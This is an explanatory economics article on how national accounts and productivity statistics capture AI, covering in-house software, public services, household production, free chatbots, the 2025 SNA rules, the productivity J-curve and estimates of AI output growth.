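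We can roughly estimate the effect on GDP. Removing the accessories lowers core inflation over the four months by 0.16 percentage points at an annual rate. Making the smaller quality adjustment as well brings the total reduction to 0.42 points. Core consumer spending is about 60% of GDP, so statisticians would have understated the annual rate of real GDP growth by about 0.1 to 0.25 points. Over a full year the error would be much smaller, because the category added only about 0.1 points to core inflation in the 12 months to March.

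## What happens when AI work is never sold?

Statisticians can look up a price only when somebody sells something. AI makes it easier for companies, government offices and families to do work for themselves instead of buying it, or to do it with fewer paid staff. The effect on GDP depends on who does the work and what they produce, because statisticians have different rules for a company's everyday work, the software it makes for itself, public services and unpaid work at home.

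### An HR service for $10

SemiAnalysis calls it a "boundary shift" when a company stops buying a service and starts doing the work itself, such as when it replaces a $10,000 human resources (HR) service with $10 of AI. Nominal GDP doesn't fall by the $9,990 saved at first, because the buyer's value added rises by the same amount. Suppose the buyer sells $60,000 of furniture to households, and neither the HR provider nor the AI company has suppliers.

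| | Before AI | AI, same furniture prices | AI, whole saving passed on to households |
|---|---|---|---|
| HR provider's value added | $10,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Buyer's value added | $50,000 | $59,990 | $50,000 |
| AI company's value added | $0 | $10 | $10 |
| Nominal GDP | $60,000 | $60,000 | $50,010 |
| Real GDP | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |

Nominal GDP falls by $9,990 if competition later forces the buyer to pass the whole saving on to households. Real GDP should still be right, because statisticians can see that furniture has become 17% cheaper even if they know nothing about the HR work.

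The company gives up more than the $10, because an employee has to write the prompts and check the results. If this takes ten hours that she would have spent designing chairs, the company also loses some output, and that loss doesn't appear on any invoice.

The $9,990 figure would be right from the start if the buyer were a government agency. The agency doesn't sell its services at a market price, so statisticians value them at what they cost to produce. When the HR bill falls by $9,990, the recorded value of the agency's services falls by the same amount, and no rise in profit offsets it.

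### Software that a company writes for itself

Statisticians also value at cost the software that ordinary companies write for their own use. This software counts as investment, and so as a final use, even though nobody buys it. Suppose a bank pays a team of programmers $20 million a year to write new software. With AI, it gets the same software by paying $12 million for programmers and $1 million for AI services.

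| $ million | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers' pay | 20 | 12 |
| AI services | 0 | 1 |
| Recorded investment | 20 | 13 |
| Real investment if the price index doesn't change | 20 | 13 |
| Real investment if the price index falls by 35% | 20 | 20 |

Recorded investment and nominal GDP each fall by $7 million. The programmers lose $8 million of pay and the AI company gains $1 million. Unlike the buyer of the HR service, the bank makes no extra profit in the national accounts, because statisticians treat the cost of writing software as the cost of acquiring an asset, not as an expense. The bank has $7 million more in cash, but statisticians record $7 million less software.

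Real GDP stays the same only if the price index for this software falls by 35%, because $13 million ÷ 0.65 is $20 million. The bank could instead keep its budget at $20 million and get 54% more software. Recorded investment wouldn't change, and the statistics would show the extra software only if the price index fell.

The error gets larger as AI does more of the work. Coyle and Poquiz point out that AI can now produce designs, written content and advertising jingles at almost no cost. A firm may use them for years, but valuing them at cost would make them appear almost worthless.

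Statisticians don't collect the bank's actual costs either. BEA's *Private Fixed Investment* (2019), the American handbook on investment statistics, describes how the bureau multiplies the number of programmers and systems analysts in each industry by their wages. It then halves the result, because it assumes these workers spend half their time on new or improved software. If AI took over routine maintenance and programmers spent three-quarters of their time on new software, this method would miss the change.

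The bureau estimates purchased inputs from their usual ratio to pay, and it gets that ratio mainly from an economic census. Until it updates the ratio, it may miss the bank's $1 million of AI and record a 40% fall in investment instead of 35%. For the current quarter, it projects spending on in-house software from employment in four industries with many computer jobs. Layoffs at software firms can therefore lower the first estimate of GDP even if companies are writing as much software as before.

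### Does the price index allow for faster programmers?

BEA makes some allowance for programmers' productivity through the price index it uses to deflate in-house software, not by measuring how much software they write. This is its index for custom software, a weighted average of the price of packaged software and the cost of producing software. The cost part is based on the wages of programmers and systems analysts and the price of purchased inputs. BEA lowers this part for productivity growth, mainly using the Bureau of Labor Statistics' index of total factor productivity (TFP).

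Since 2007, BEA has combined this TFP index with its own measure of productivity in custom software (Fleming 2024, *Enterprise Information and Communications Technology Software Pricing and Developer Productivity Measurement*). For packaged software, BEA also subtracts about 3.2 percentage points a year from the official producer price index to account for quality improvements the index misses.

Suppose the index's two parts have equal weight. Programmers' wages and other costs rise by 4%, BEA subtracts 1.5 points for productivity, and packaged software gets 3% cheaper. The index then falls by 0.25%. If AI cut the cost of in-house software by 35% that year, the index would fall by only 19% even if the productivity allowance captured the whole cut, because half of the index follows packaged software, which got only 3% cheaper.

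The actual index has never fallen nearly that fast. According to FRED's *Price Index for Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products* (2025), which publishes BEA's figures, the index for in-house software fell by 0.7% in 2024, bringing its total fall since 1985 to 19%. A national index would have to fall by 35% only if the average firm saved as much as the bank in the example. Even so, the index's decline slowed from about 2.2% a year between 2015 and 2021 to only 0.6% a year between 2021 and 2024, when AI coding assistants were spreading. Rising pay for programmers could explain the slowdown, since pay goes directly into the index.

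The index may have been wrong even before generative AI. Fleming estimated what companies spent to produce software, including cloud computing and open-source code as well as programmers, and adjusted for productivity. He found that the price of business software fell by 6.4% a year between 2015 and 2021, while the official index showed a fall of 2% a year. Correcting this would have added about 0.1 percentage points a year to real GDP growth. At the same ratio, if AI made business software 10% cheaper in one year and the index missed it, measured growth would be about 0.2 points too low.

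This error also affects TFP in later years. *AI and the rise of software investment* (Maharaj, Forshay and Janocha Redmond, 2026) explains that the Bureau of Labor Statistics captures firms' use of AI through its measure of software capital. If statisticians underestimate how much software firms have, they will underestimate capital and attribute too much of later growth to TFP.

### Fewer clerks, the same permits

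Suppose a city office employs 100 clerks at $60,000 each to issue a million permits a year. It then buys $200,000 of AI and issues the same number of permits with 80 clerks.

| | Before AI | After AI, valued at cost | After AI, permits counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 100 | 80 | 80 |
| Permits | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| Nominal output | $6 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| Real output | $6 million | $5 million | $6 million |

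When statisticians value the service at cost, they record a 17% fall in output even though nobody goes without a permit. Measured productivity doesn't change, because value added per clerk is still $60,000. If the 20 former clerks add $1.2 million of value in private jobs, recorded GDP will be only $0.2 million higher than before AI, when it should be $1.2 million higher.

Statisticians can avoid this error by counting the permits. European Union rules require direct measures of output for services to individuals, mainly health care and education, where statisticians can count treatments and pupils. Britain also counts cases in benefits administration and parts of its court system. Defence and policy advice have no obvious unit to count, so these countries usually estimate their output from costs. The United States estimates most of its government output this way.

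Kuosmanen and Zhou (2025), in *Paradoxes of the public sector productivity measurement*, are sceptical of both methods. They show that counting services doesn't help if statisticians then multiply the number of each service by its current unit cost. A permit cost $6 before AI and costs $5 afterwards, so a million permits would again be worth $5 million. Statisticians avoid this problem if they value both years' permits at the original $6, as in the table.

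They also argue that a real improvement can lower measured TFP. Suppose a free AI chatbot lets a clinic see 25% more patients with the same staff and budget. Because the clinic's output is valued at cost, its recorded output doesn't change. An analyst who compared that output with what the staff could now produce would find a 20% fall in TFP (1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8). Ordinary growth accounting doesn't make this comparison. It would show zero TFP growth, since neither recorded output nor inputs changed, which misses the improvement but doesn't turn it into a decline.

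Counting the services provided can also miss AI's benefits, because the best use of AI may be to make a service unnecessary. If a chatbot explains a tax form so well that people stop phoning the tax office, the number of calls answered will fall. Coyle and Poquiz expect much of AI's benefit in public services to come from better results rather than more cases. To capture this, statisticians would have to measure whether people filed the right tax return, which is much harder than counting calls.

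### A family drafts its own contract

Suppose a family that used to pay a lawyer $500 to draft a contract with a builder now writes it with a free chatbot. If the family saves the $500 and nothing else changes, household consumption and GDP both fall by $500. If it spends the $500 on restaurant meals, nominal GDP stays the same, but the family now has both the meals and a contract.

A company that did this would have lower costs and more profit, as in the HR example. A family has no profit in the national accounts, so the saving doesn't appear anywhere. A better price index wouldn't capture it, because the family produced the contract with its own unpaid work instead of buying a cheaper version of the lawyer's service. GDP leaves out nearly all services that people provide for themselves.

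Economists still regard much of this work as production. They often use the "third-party criterion" that Margaret Reid proposed in 1934, which counts an activity as production if you could pay someone else to do it. Drafting a contract is therefore production, but watching a film isn't. Coyle, Codreanu and Turrell (2026) argue in *AI, household time, and productivity* that becoming better at such work matters economically. Statistical agencies, however, collect far less data on it than on paid work. Household production is worth 63% of GDP, according to a British estimate cited by SemiAnalysis.

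AI also speeds up work that families were doing themselves, and this leaves GDP unchanged. UCLA Anderson Review, a business school's research magazine, gives the example of a leaking tap. Finding out how to fix it used to take 20 to 30 minutes of searching forums and videos, and ChatGPT can now write instructions in under two minutes. The family saves time, but GDP doesn't fall because the family wasn't paying anyone for this work before.

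### Output-saving technical change

In 2017 the economists Charles Hulten and Leonard Nakamura gave a name to cases like the family's contract. Most technical progress saves resources, because firms learn to produce the same output with less labour or material. Hulten and Nakamura described a second kind, "output-saving technical change", in which consumers learn to get the same benefit from fewer purchases. In a simplified form:

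benefit to consumers = benefit per dollar of purchases × purchases

A family that spends $50,500 a year and learns to get 1% more out of each dollar could live equally well on $50,000. TFP wouldn't capture this improvement, because it compares firms' output with their inputs and doesn't measure how well people use what they buy.

Coyle and Poquiz expect AI to have this effect when chatbots assess patients' symptoms or speed up legal work. They warn that recorded output could fall while people are as well off as before, or better off. This describes the family's contract well, but it applies less well to legal work for companies, because the saving then appears in the client's value added. They also note that total output may eventually rise. If the lawyer uses her free time to help another client, the $500 returns to GDP and the first family still has its contract.

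### What are free chatbots worth?

A free chatbot uses real resources but may add nothing to recorded GDP. Suppose an AI company spends $60 million on staff and $40 million on electricity to provide one, and earns nothing from it. Its value added is −$40 million, which is $60 million of pay minus a $100 million loss. If the electricity company has no suppliers, its value added is $40 million. The two add up to zero, so GDP is the same as if nobody had produced the chatbot, even though people use it every day.

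To find out what such services are worth to users, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked Americans how much money they would want in return for giving them up. They offered each person in their survey one amount, chosen at random between $1 and $500, to go without all AI tools for a month. The share of people who refused each amount shows how many value AI more highly than that, and from these shares they estimated an average value per user. The result is an estimate of consumer surplus, which is the benefit people get from something beyond what they pay for it:

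annual consumer surplus = average monthly value × number of users × 12

For March 2026 this was $124.50 × 115.3 million × 12, or $172 billion. The most recent estimate, from Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*, is $183 billion for July 2026, up from $116 billion a year earlier. The estimate has risen since March because there are more users, even though the average value per user fell slightly.

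The total depends heavily on a small number of people. In March, half of all users would have given up AI for less than about $11 a month. If everyone had valued it at that median, the total would have been about $16 billion. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that 12% of people refused even $500. If 12% of users would turn down any offer up to $500, they account for $60 of the $124.50 average.

The estimate could be too low, because it caps each person's value at $500 a month. It could also be too high, because it is easier to turn down a hypothetical $500 than a real one. A study that actually paid people to give up access would be more convincing.

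Some of the value also comes from paid work, since 49% of those surveyed used AI for their jobs. If an employee refuses $100 because AI helps her earn a bonus, the work behind that bonus may already be in GDP. If she refuses because AI lets her finish early, the gain is free time, which GDP leaves out. The survey doesn't separate the two, so we can't add the $183 billion to GDP to get the economy's true output.

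### Should GDP include this value?

A more basic reason not to add consumer surplus to GDP is that GDP leaves it out for everything else too. A family might be willing to pay $1,000 a month for running water, but if its bill is $40, GDP includes only the $40. Adding the surplus from AI but not from water would make AI look far more important than water. Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead include consumer surplus in a separate measure, GDP-B (the B stands for benefits). Collis, who helped create GDP-B, agrees that GDP isn't meant to measure welfare.

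Other economists think statisticians could include free services in GDP itself, using a method closer to their usual one for other products. Nakamura, Samuels and Soloveichik (2026), in *The Progression of “Free” Digital Content to AI*, treat free content as barter, in which people get a service in return for their attention to advertising or marketing. Including this content would have raised annual real GDP growth by 0.09 percentage points between 1995 and 2022, and by 0.22 points between 2022 and 2025.

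The figure covers free media as well as AI, so AI's share must be smaller than 0.22 points. But the contribution more than doubled around the time chatbots appeared. Barter fits into GDP better than consumer surplus does, because barter is a transaction with two sides. However, including it would make GDP less useful to governments and central banks for judging how much tax can be collected and how much people can spend, because an imputed chatbot subscription provides no money for either.

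The obvious remedy for AI that people do pay for is a better price index. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP failing to capture AI* (2026) compares the problem to measuring the prices of computers and cars, for which statisticians have long used "hedonic" adjustment. They treat a product as a bundle of characteristics, such as speed and memory, and compare the price of the same bundle over time.

The measured fall in AI prices depends greatly on the method. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) first tracked the price of using each AI model from month to month, as statistical agencies do for software, and found that prices fell by about 10% a year. When Zhu adjusted for the models' quality using benchmark scores, the fall was about 52% a year.

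Even the direction of the price change is uncertain for some buyers. Newer models use many more tokens on each task, and Zhu found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling. The quality adjustment is also sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. When Zhu left out benchmarks whose questions might have leaked into the models' training data, the ranking of the models hardly changed, but the estimated annual price change moved by 0.49 log points, about two-thirds of the original estimate.

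A better price index for AI would also change GDP by less than these figures suggest. When a law firm buys an AI subscription, an error in measuring its price cancels out in GDP, as it did with the manufacturer's audit. A better index would do little to measure improvements in free chatbots, because there is no spending to deflate when the price is zero both before and after.

The remaining option is a satellite account, a set of figures that statisticians link to the national accounts but keep out of GDP. In *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) call on statistical agencies to start building one for AI. They estimate that the American AI sector produced about $250 billion of GDP in 2025 and that its quality-adjusted output was growing by about 2,600% a year. Britain's Office for National Statistics is already working on something similar, described in *Measuring artificial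 intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*.

Korinek and McKelvey's growth rate is a good argument for keeping such figures separate. $250 billion is about 0.8% of American GDP. If 0.8% of the economy grew by 2,600% and statisticians valued everything at the earlier year's prices, real GDP would rise by more than 20% in a year, but hardly anyone would feel that much better off.

Separate accounts for households would cover the family's contract, but the usual method for these accounts has the same flaw as valuing government services at cost. Coyle and Poquiz explain that statisticians value unpaid work at the wages of someone hired to do it. Suppose a family used to spend five hours on its tax return and now needs one hour with AI. At $30 an hour, the recorded value falls from $150 to $30, even though the family completes the same return.

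## How are AI spending and the reorganisation around it recorded?

A company that adopts AI pays for it, and its staff spend time learning to use it. Statisticians can see the payments, although they often can't tell that the money went on AI. They can't see most of the time staff spend learning, so productivity can look worse than it is while companies are still adapting.

### Where does a dollar spent on AI go?

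The same $20 chatbot subscription can raise GDP by $20 or not at all, depending on who buys it. The table adapts examples from Carpinelli and colleagues. It assumes that an American company provides the AI using only American inputs, that buyers don't cut their other spending, and that the businesses sell no more than before.

| Spending | How statisticians record it | Immediate effect on GDP |
|---|---|---|
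| A family pays $20 for a chatbot | Household consumption | +$20 |
| A law firm pays $20 for the same chatbot | Intermediate input | None |
| A government agency pays $20 for it | Government consumption | +$20 |
| A foreign company pays $20 for it | Export | +$20 |
| An AI company spends $20 on training a new model | Investment | +$20 |
| A telephone company pays $20 for custom AI software | Investment | +$20 |

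The law firm and the telephone company are both businesses, but only the telephone company gets an asset it will use for years. International rules treat a software licence as an asset if the buyer expects to use it in production for more than a year and takes on the risks and rewards of ownership. They treat regular payments without a long-term contract, such as most chatbot subscriptions, as payments for a service.

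In *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence*, Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2025) describe a software designer who pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator and uses it to write a program that another company buys for $100. The program counts as investment and the $25 as an intermediate input, so GDP rises by $100, of which $25 is the AI company's value added and $75 the designer's. AI may have contributed more than $25, because if it also let the designer finish sooner, that benefit is part of the designer's profit, and statisticians can't separate it from the rest.

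Training a model and running one also affect GDP differently. The free chatbot in the previous section cost $100 million to provide and added nothing to GDP. If the AI company spent the same $100 million on training a new model, GDP would rise by $100 million, because research and development counts as investment and statisticians value it at cost. Carpinelli and colleagues caution that this depends on the company reporting the spending as research and development.

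Nobody knows how much AI output goes to final uses. Carpinelli and colleagues assumed in January 2026 that a large share did, because few ordinary businesses had adopted AI. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, say that most AI production is an intermediate input. But in their figures for 2025, training makes up 40% of AI output ($110 billion of $274 billion), and it counts as investment, a final use. So their statement holds only if businesses buy most of the remaining 60%.

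The American accounts have no separate line for AI. According to Highfill and colleagues, the detailed tables distinguish three types of powered saw blade for woodworking but combine AI software with all other software. Economists must therefore estimate AI's effects indirectly. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts* found that AI raised productivity, but the result was less robust under a different assumption about when AI became widespread.

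### AI and data in the 2025 rules

Countries compile GDP according to the System of National Accounts (SNA), an international manual. The 2008 edition doesn't mention AI. The 2025 edition gives AI its own line within computer software. The Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts recommended this change in *Improving the visibility of Artificial Intelligence in the national accounts*. The working group proposed defining AI as programs that run a system "capable of recognition, reasoning, communication, and prediction" similar to a person's.

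Recording AI separately won't change GDP, because AI already counts as software. The separate figure will show how much companies invest in AI, but not how much they spend on subscriptions. It will also leave out AI inside machines, so a self-driving tractor will still count as a tractor.

The new treatment of data in the 2025 rules will raise GDP. At present, statisticians count a database as investment if a company buys it, but not if the company compiles it for its own use. An insurer may use its records of past claims for years to set prices, yet the cost of compiling them counts as an ordinary expense. Under the new rules, that cost will count as investment.

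Statisticians could count training data twice, once as data and once as part of the AI it is used to train. To avoid this, the working group leaves training data out of the value of AI that a company builds for itself. Suppose a bank spends $10 million on training data and $5 million on the rest of an AI system. Statisticians will record $10 million of investment in data and $5 million in AI. If the bank bought the finished system for $15 million, they would record all of it as investment in AI. Total investment is the same, but companies that buy AI will appear to invest more in it than companies that build their own.

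Santiago Calderón (2026), in *Toward Economics Statistics On*, estimated how the data rule would affect American GDP. The method multiplies the pay in each occupation by the share of time its workers spend creating lasting data, then adds other costs. That share is 30% for accountants, 25% for paralegals and 90% for data entry staff. If a company has ten accountants who earn $100,000 each, the method counts $300,000 of their pay as investment in data. If other costs add another $300,000, the total investment is $600,000.

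On this basis, American organisations invested $875 billion in their own data in 2024, or about 3% of GDP. But counting it would have raised GDP growth by only 0.07 percentage points a year between 2002 and 2024. A simple formula shows why the effect is so small:

change in GDP growth ≈ data's share of GDP × (growth of data investment − growth of GDP)

Real investment in data grew by about 4.5% a year and GDP by 2.2%, so the formula gives 0.03 × 2.3, or 0.07 points.

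Counting data as capital lowers growth in total factor productivity (TFP) by about 0.02 percentage points a year, according to Samuels, Santiago Calderón and Garner (2026) in *The Impact of Capitalizing Data on Productivity Growth in the U.S.* Companies produced a little more than the official figures show, but they also had more capital to do it with. Information technology's contribution to growth rises by about a third, because data is counted as part of information technology.

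Statisticians value this data at cost, like in-house software, so they need a price index that falls when the work gets faster. The proposed index adjusts for productivity growth using a five-year average from two computing industries. If AI let paralegals build databases faster, the index would miss the improvement unless productivity also rose in those industries, and even then it would take five years to fully reflect a sudden change. Countries aim to adopt the new rules in 2029 or 2030, so this doesn't affect current GDP figures.

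### The productivity J-curve

Even the 2025 rules leave out most of the time that employees spend redesigning their work and learning to use AI. Suppose a consultancy's staff work 100,000 hours a year and produce $10 million of value added, or $100 an hour. For two years they spend 10% of their hours on redesign and training. Then they return to full-time client work and produce 5% more per hour.

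| | Before | Years 1 and 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on client work | 100,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |
| Hours spent on redesign and training | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |
| Recorded value added | $10 million | $9 million | $10.5 million |
| Unrecorded investment, at $100 an hour | $0 | $1 million a year | $0 |
| Recorded output per hour | $100 | $90 | $105 |
| Output per hour including the investment | $100 | $100 | $105 |

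Recorded productivity falls by 10% in the first year and rises by 17% in the third. If statisticians counted redesign and training as investment, productivity would stay the same for two years and then rise by 5%.

The 5% gain is real, but the consultancy gave up $2 million of output to get $0.5 million a year, so it needs four years to recover the cost. If it had spent the $2 million on machines, statisticians would attribute part of the later gain to capital. Because they don't know the forgone output was an investment, they attribute the whole gain to TFP.

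Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, named this pattern after the shape of a graph that dips and then rises above its starting point. Their argument applies to any technology that requires large investments statisticians miss. In simplified form, official TFP growth is too low when:

s_I × g_I > s_K × g_K

s_I is unrecorded investment as a share of output, and g_I is its growth rate. On the right-hand side, s_K is the share of income earned by the unrecorded capital that has built up, and g_K is that capital's growth rate. When the right-hand side is larger, official TFP growth is too high.

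For example, early in a technology's adoption, unrecorded investment might be 2% of output and growing by 50% a year, while unrecorded capital earns 1% of income and grows by 30% a year. Official TFP growth is then too low by about 0.7 percentage points (1.0 − 0.3). Later, investment might stop growing while the capital earns 4% of income and still grows by 10% a year. Official TFP growth is then too high by 0.4 percentage points.

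The condition depends on how fast the investment grows, so a large amount of redesign doesn't meet it by itself. The consultancy spends as much time on redesign in the second year as in the first, but its recorded productivity falls only in the first. If American workers went from spending no time on AI redesign to spending 1% of their hours on it, recorded output would be about 0.6% lower, assuming that labour's share of income is 60%. That would cancel about a third of the 1.7% gain implied by workers' reports of the time AI saves them. But there is no reliable estimate of how many hours people spend on redesign.

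Broader figures suggest that this kind of investment is growing, but not explosively. Channels TV's *AI boom drives intangible investment to record level* (2026) reported estimates from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, that real investment in intangible assets grew by 5.5% a year between 2020 and 2025, compared with 3.2% for tangible assets. Investment in organisational capital, the category closest to redesign, grew by 4.9% a year between 2013 and 2023. If unrecorded capital grew at about the same rate, the two sides of the condition would be nearly equal. A J-curve for generative AI would therefore require investment to have grown much faster since 2023, which could be the case without being visible in these averages.

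Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson also applied their method to computers and software. They used share prices to infer how much unrecorded investment companies had made alongside their recorded purchases. With this investment included, the level of American TFP in 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure. The gap had built up over decades, and spread over 30 years it would come to about 0.5 percentage points a year. The estimate depends on investors having valued the companies correctly.

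### What would count against a J-curve?

A rise in productivity can be taken as evidence that AI is working, but the J-curve also makes a fall easy to explain away, because it predicts a later rise. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), which cites the 15.9% estimate, says the returns on AI are "there, but delayed". It also says the delay can last 20 to 30 years for major technologies, so no result from the 2020s could prove the theory wrong. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) similarly places AI-assisted programming at the bottom of the curve, which assumes that a rise is coming.

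*Scarce Inputs and the Growth of Innovative Firms* (2026) warns against assuming that weak early results will always be followed by gains. It adds that a company that grows after adopting AI may simply have taken customers from its rivals.

Researchers can test the J-curve theory by measuring redesign and training directly. Companies that spend more time on them should have a larger dip at first and a larger gain later. The theory would be doubtful if companies that made no such effort did just as badly, or if those that made a large effort were still no better off after a period the researchers had set in advance.

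The best support so far comes from factories. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* cites 2025 research on Census Bureau data in which most firms that adopted industrial AI had production disruptions at first and improvements later. That is the expected sequence, but factory systems differ from office chatbots. For example, a company may have to stop a production line to install AI on it.

The evidence from banks is weaker. *The Innovation Tax* (2026) compared American banks before and after they first mentioned generative AI in their official filings. Relative to other banks, their return on assets was about 0.1 percentage points lower in the quarter before the first mention and 0.3 points higher in the quarter of the mention. The paper describes this as a J-curve in which banks paid for preparations before adopting AI. But a bank can hardly redesign its work and profit from it within three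 months. Banks may also be more willing to talk about AI when business is improving, and return on assets measures profit rather than productivity.

*Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) proposes a better method than comparing companies by when they chose to adopt or announce AI. It would measure how much of each company's work generative AI could do, using data from before the technology was available, so a later rise in profits couldn't have affected the measure. The paper's model also lets the effect of AI build up from zero to its full size after adoption. This allows for a delay but not an initial fall, so a test of the J-curve would have to let the effect be negative at first.

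Surveys show little sign of a large dip. A company that moved a tenth of its hours from client work to redesign would probably notice lower sales per employee, but 89% of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had had no effect on theirs. Staff may still have done the redesign in the time AI saved them, which would leave sales unchanged. A J-curve is a plausible reason to expect larger gains later, but the weak results so far are not evidence for it, because they would look the same if AI had saved little useful time.

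### How fast is AI output growing?

Korinek and McKelvey tried to measure the production of AI itself. They used the types of chip in American AI data centres, and estimates of how much electricity the centres use, to work out how many hours the chips ran. They then multiplied the hours for each type of chip by its hourly rental price. A million chips running all year at $2 an hour, for example, would count as $17.5 billion of spending. The figures are therefore the rental value of the computing, not what companies paid.

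| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI computing | $37 billion | $90 billion | $219 billion |
| Computing capacity, in millions of Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent | 1.1 | 3.4 | 10.7 |
| Growth in quality-adjusted AI output | | 2,290% | 2,271% |

Spending grew about sixfold in two years. Computing capacity grew faster, almost tenfold, because newer chips do more for the same money. The growth of more than 2,000% a year comes mainly from the price index.

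To build the index, Korinek and McKelvey sorted AI models into tiers by benchmark score. Each month they found the cheapest model in each tier on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, and compared its price per token with the previous month's. A new top tier entered the index only in its second month, so that an expensive new model wouldn't look like a price increase. The price per token at a given level of ability fell by about 97% a year, but models' answers became 2.2 times as long each year. Taking both into account, the price of the same amount of AI work fell by about 94% a year.

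Spending on running AI models grew 2.45-fold in 2024. Each dollar bought 16 times as much, so output grew about 39-fold. The computing needed to train a model to a given level of performance fell by about two-thirds a year, so training output grew about ninefold. Combining the two gives the 2,290% figure. Korinek and McKelvey assumed that companies split their computing equally between training and running models, because there are hardly any data on this.

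With Zhu's quality-adjusted price index, described in the previous section, the output from running models would have grown about fivefold in 2024, not 39-fold. That index fell more slowly, by 52% a year instead of 94%.

### How much of that growth belongs in GDP?

Korinek and McKelvey calculate that if all the quality improvements passed directly into final output, they would add 2 percentage points to real GDP in 2024 and 4 points in 2025. They present this as an upper bound, but it depends heavily on the method because AI prices changed so much within a year. The AI sector's growth in 2025 would add about 9% to GDP measured at 2024 prices, but less than 1% at 2025 prices. The Fisher formula, which averages the two, gives roughly 5%, close to their 2025 figure.

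Most improvements in business AI don't pass into final output like this. When a law firm gets better AI for the same money, the AI company's real output rises, but so do the law firm's real purchases, and the two cancel out in GDP, as with the manufacturer's audit. If better AI lets the firm produce an extra $500 worth of advice for families, real GDP rises by $500. Whether statisticians notice the increase depends on the price index for legal advice, not the one for AI.

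Errors in AI prices affect measured GDP growth when AI goes to a final use. Suppose households and foreign buyers bought a third of the $164 billion of AI services that Korinek and McKelvey estimate for 2025, or about 0.18% of GDP. If the official price index fell by 10% when it should have fallen by 50%, measured growth would be too low by about 0.07 percentage points. Training, at $110 billion, was about 0.35% of GDP. If statisticians missed the whole two-thirds fall in the cost of training a model of a given quality, measured growth would be too low by roughly another 0.2 points. The total, very approximately 0.3 points, is far below 4 points.

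It could still be too high, because better benchmark scores don't always make AI more useful. A family that uses a chatbot to plan meals may get nothing from a model that is twice as good at mathematics. Conversable Economist makes a similar point, that extra speed and power may be worth a lot up to some level and much less beyond it. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge this problem and note that people often use powerful models for simple tasks.

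Korinek and McKelvey are concerned that errors in measuring AI could noticeably affect headline GDP in the future, but they don't claim that this is happening today. Earlier research found that statisticians had underestimated the output of computer chips and internet services, but not by enough to explain slow productivity growth. Those technologies helped people to work, so the gains were limited by how much people could do with them. If AI replaces people instead, Korinek and McKelvey expect that limit to weaken. Buyers would then compare the price of AI with wages, not with the price of last year's AI, and the price might stop falling so fast. This is possible, but it depends on what AI will be able to do, which today's output figures can't show.

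### Separate accounts for AI

A satellite account would let statisticians publish such estimates without changing GDP. The Bureau of Economic Analysis has satellite accounts for outdoor recreation and the marine economy, and Highfill and colleagues explain how the bureau could make one for AI. Statisticians would choose the relevant products, such as chips, software, computing services and research, and estimate how much of each is AI. They would then calculate the associated value added and employment. The bureau's director, Arora (2026), promised in June to release experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy before the end of the year.

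Korinek and McKelvey propose a more unusual account, which treats AI as if it were a separate island trading with the rest of the economy. The island imports electricity and human labour, exports AI services and invests in new models. For 2025:

$110 billion of training + $164 billion of services − $23 billion of electricity and labour ≈ $250 billion

The services figure assumes that AI companies charge 1.5 times what the computing costs them. Because the method is based on computing rather than sales, it includes free chatbots, which ordinary GDP misses. But it would also count computing that produced nothing useful.

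Neither account would measure what happens inside the companies that use AI. Brookings' *Counting AI* suggests that AI companies report how many tokens each industry uses, so that statisticians could compare changes in AI use with changes in productivity. But this wouldn't record the time staff spend reorganising work around AI. An OECD working paper, *Advancing the Measurement of Investments in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), comes closer by including corporate training in its estimates of AI investment in the European Union. To test the J-curve properly, statistical agencies would also have to ask companies how many hours their staff spend on this reorganisation, and follow the same companies for several years.

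## What do the official figures show so far?

There are no separate accounts for AI, so economists have to look for its effects in the ordinary productivity statistics. Those figures have improved, with nonfarm business productivity 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. The bureau's *News Releases* gives a first estimate of 3.6% annualized growth for the third quarter alone. The table compares the growth over the year with averages from Syverson.

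| Period | Growth in labour productivity per year |
|---|---|
| 1995–2004 | Nearly 3.0% |
| 2010s | About 1.5% |
| Since mid-2022 | About 2.2% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 (first estimate) | 2.1% |

Productivity is growing faster than in the 2010s, but not as fast as during the computer boom. If it grew 2.2% a year instead of 1.5% for ten years, GDP per person would end up 7% higher.

Total factor productivity (TFP) looks less impressive, growing by 1.5% in 2024 and only 0.8% in 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports that private nonfarm businesses produced 2.6% more in 2025, using 2.7% more capital and 1.1% more labour. Growth in both output and TFP slowed in each of the last two years, while more people were using AI. Even so, 0.8% is above the average for 2007 to 2019, when TFP added 0.56 percentage points a year to business output growth,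 according to the Bureau's *Total Factor Productivity Major Industry Contributions to Output*. Between 2000 and 2007 it added 1.24 points a year.

### How far can revisions move these figures?

On 8 December 2026, the bureau raised its estimate of third-quarter productivity growth from 3.6% to 4.9% (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Jumps 4.9% in Third Quarter 2026*, 2026). Because these are annual rates, the 1.3-point revision raises the level of productivity by only about 0.3%. If the earlier quarters stayed the same, growth over the year would be about 2.4% instead of 2.1%.

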